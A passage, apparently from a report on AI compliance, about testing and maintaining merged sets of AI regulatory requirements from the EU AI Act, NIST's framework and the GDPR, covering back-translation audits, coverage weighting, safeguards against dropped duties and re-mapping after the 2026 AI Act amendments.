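Translators sometimes check a translated questionnaire by asking a second person to translate it back without seeing the original. The same method works for a merged set. A reader who has only the merged text infers and lists the duties in the sources, and an auditor compares that list with the sources' actual duties.

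A reader given the incident response control would probably write that operators monitor the system, fix faults and review what went wrong, but would not guess that they must report to an authority within 15 days. Most readers given the override control would work out that people must be able to stop the system safely. The auditor can count how many of the original parts each reader recovers, and using several readers gives a better estimate than using one.

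The test also reveals where the merged set requires more than its sources do. For example, when a merge keeps the strictest version of each rule, readers may reconstruct a legal duty for every AI system even though the statute covers only high-risk ones.

The reader should not know the sources well. A compliance lawyer will supply Article 73 of the AI Act from memory and make the merged text look more complete than it is. Language models have the same problem, since their training data probably includes many copies of the Act. The test appears to be untried on merged AI requirements, but it needs no special software, and an organisation could try it on its five most serious commitments in an afternoon.

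### Safeguards and their costs

An audit finds losses after the fact. Six changes to the merge itself could prevent some of them or make them visible.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of unmatched items | Makes the merge look incomplete | In use, with some indirect experimental support |
| Source-specific additions | More text to maintain | In use, but nobody has shown that readers notice them |
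| Severity weights | Agreement on the weights | In limited use, untested |
| Rule that rare but grave items stay | A longer list, and disputes over what is grave | Proposed |
| Separate risk verdicts | Several ratings for each system | Proposed, with worked examples |
| Re-mapping when a source changes | Staff time | Software exists, but its developers have not measured the effort |

*Unmatched items.* The Secure Controls Framework marks several provisions of Article 5 of the AI Act, on prohibited practices, as having "No applicable SCF control" and a match strength of zero, so readers can see where to go back to the law. Butt and colleagues' software sorts its gaps by cause: organisational procedures, regulatory paperwork, activities that come before any control, and duties for a part of the system that a deployment lacks. The experiment by Wu and colleagues on drug rules supports labelling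 gaps explicitly, since Claude recognised them much more reliably once its instructions defined a label for them. But a list of unmatched items can contain only what someone extracted. To catch Article 73 or NIST's halt sentence, it would also need to include every part of the sources that the extractor skipped, with the reason.

Butt and colleagues suggest weighting a coverage score by legal force, severity or difficulty, but think stakeholders would first have to validate the weights. A small open-source mapping, *Compliance clause-level gap analysis*, already reports a weighted score for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives 20 clauses priorities of up to 1.00 and reports weighted coverage of 17.3 out of 17.3, or 100 per cent. Yet for Article 6, on the lawful grounds for using personal data, the best match provides only "partial" assurance. Counting that clause as half covered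 would lower the score to 97 per cent. Weights therefore help only if the score also distinguishes full matches from partial ones.

*Rare but grave items.* Under this rule, an editor cannot remove a commitment for being rare if breaking it could cause severe harm. A named person must give a written reason for removing it, and any rewording must keep the action and threshold intact. It is hard to decide what counts as grave. NIST's criterion of serious injury or death would protect almost everything in a merge about traffic, where nearly any fault could kill someone, and the rule would stop being useful. A limit such as "many deaths, or harm that nobody can reverse" would protect fewer items, but it would leave out serious wrongs to individuals, which need their own rule.

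If an organisation records the legal, measured and organisational risk verdicts separately, as Dhiman proposes, staff need to know which one governs which decision. The legal verdict can sensibly determine the minimum duties, and the measured verdict can determine where extra effort goes. Without a rule like this, people may pick the lowest of the three.

A merged set needs re-mapping when its sources change, which can happen soon after the merge. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. Besides moving dates, they extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The one provision that Butt and colleagues kept outside their data-quality merge covers this subject, so the link to that provision now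 needs checking. A revised version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is also in progress, according to the framework's web page, so many of the other links will need checking too.

With trace links, an editor can take a marked-up text such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), find the amended articles and look up only the controls that cite them. Butt and colleagues' software lets users add or change single items without rebuilding the catalogue, though they have not measured how long an update takes. Dhiman keeps the mapping in a version-controlled file and expects the links to controls and evidence to need periodic revision while the eight broad domains stay the same.

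This method misses whatever the first merge lost. The European Commission's *Article 73* now summarises the duty as reporting to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, whereas the original paragraph mentioned only the authorities. An editor who searched the twelve controls for references to Article 73 would find none and conclude that nothing needed updating.
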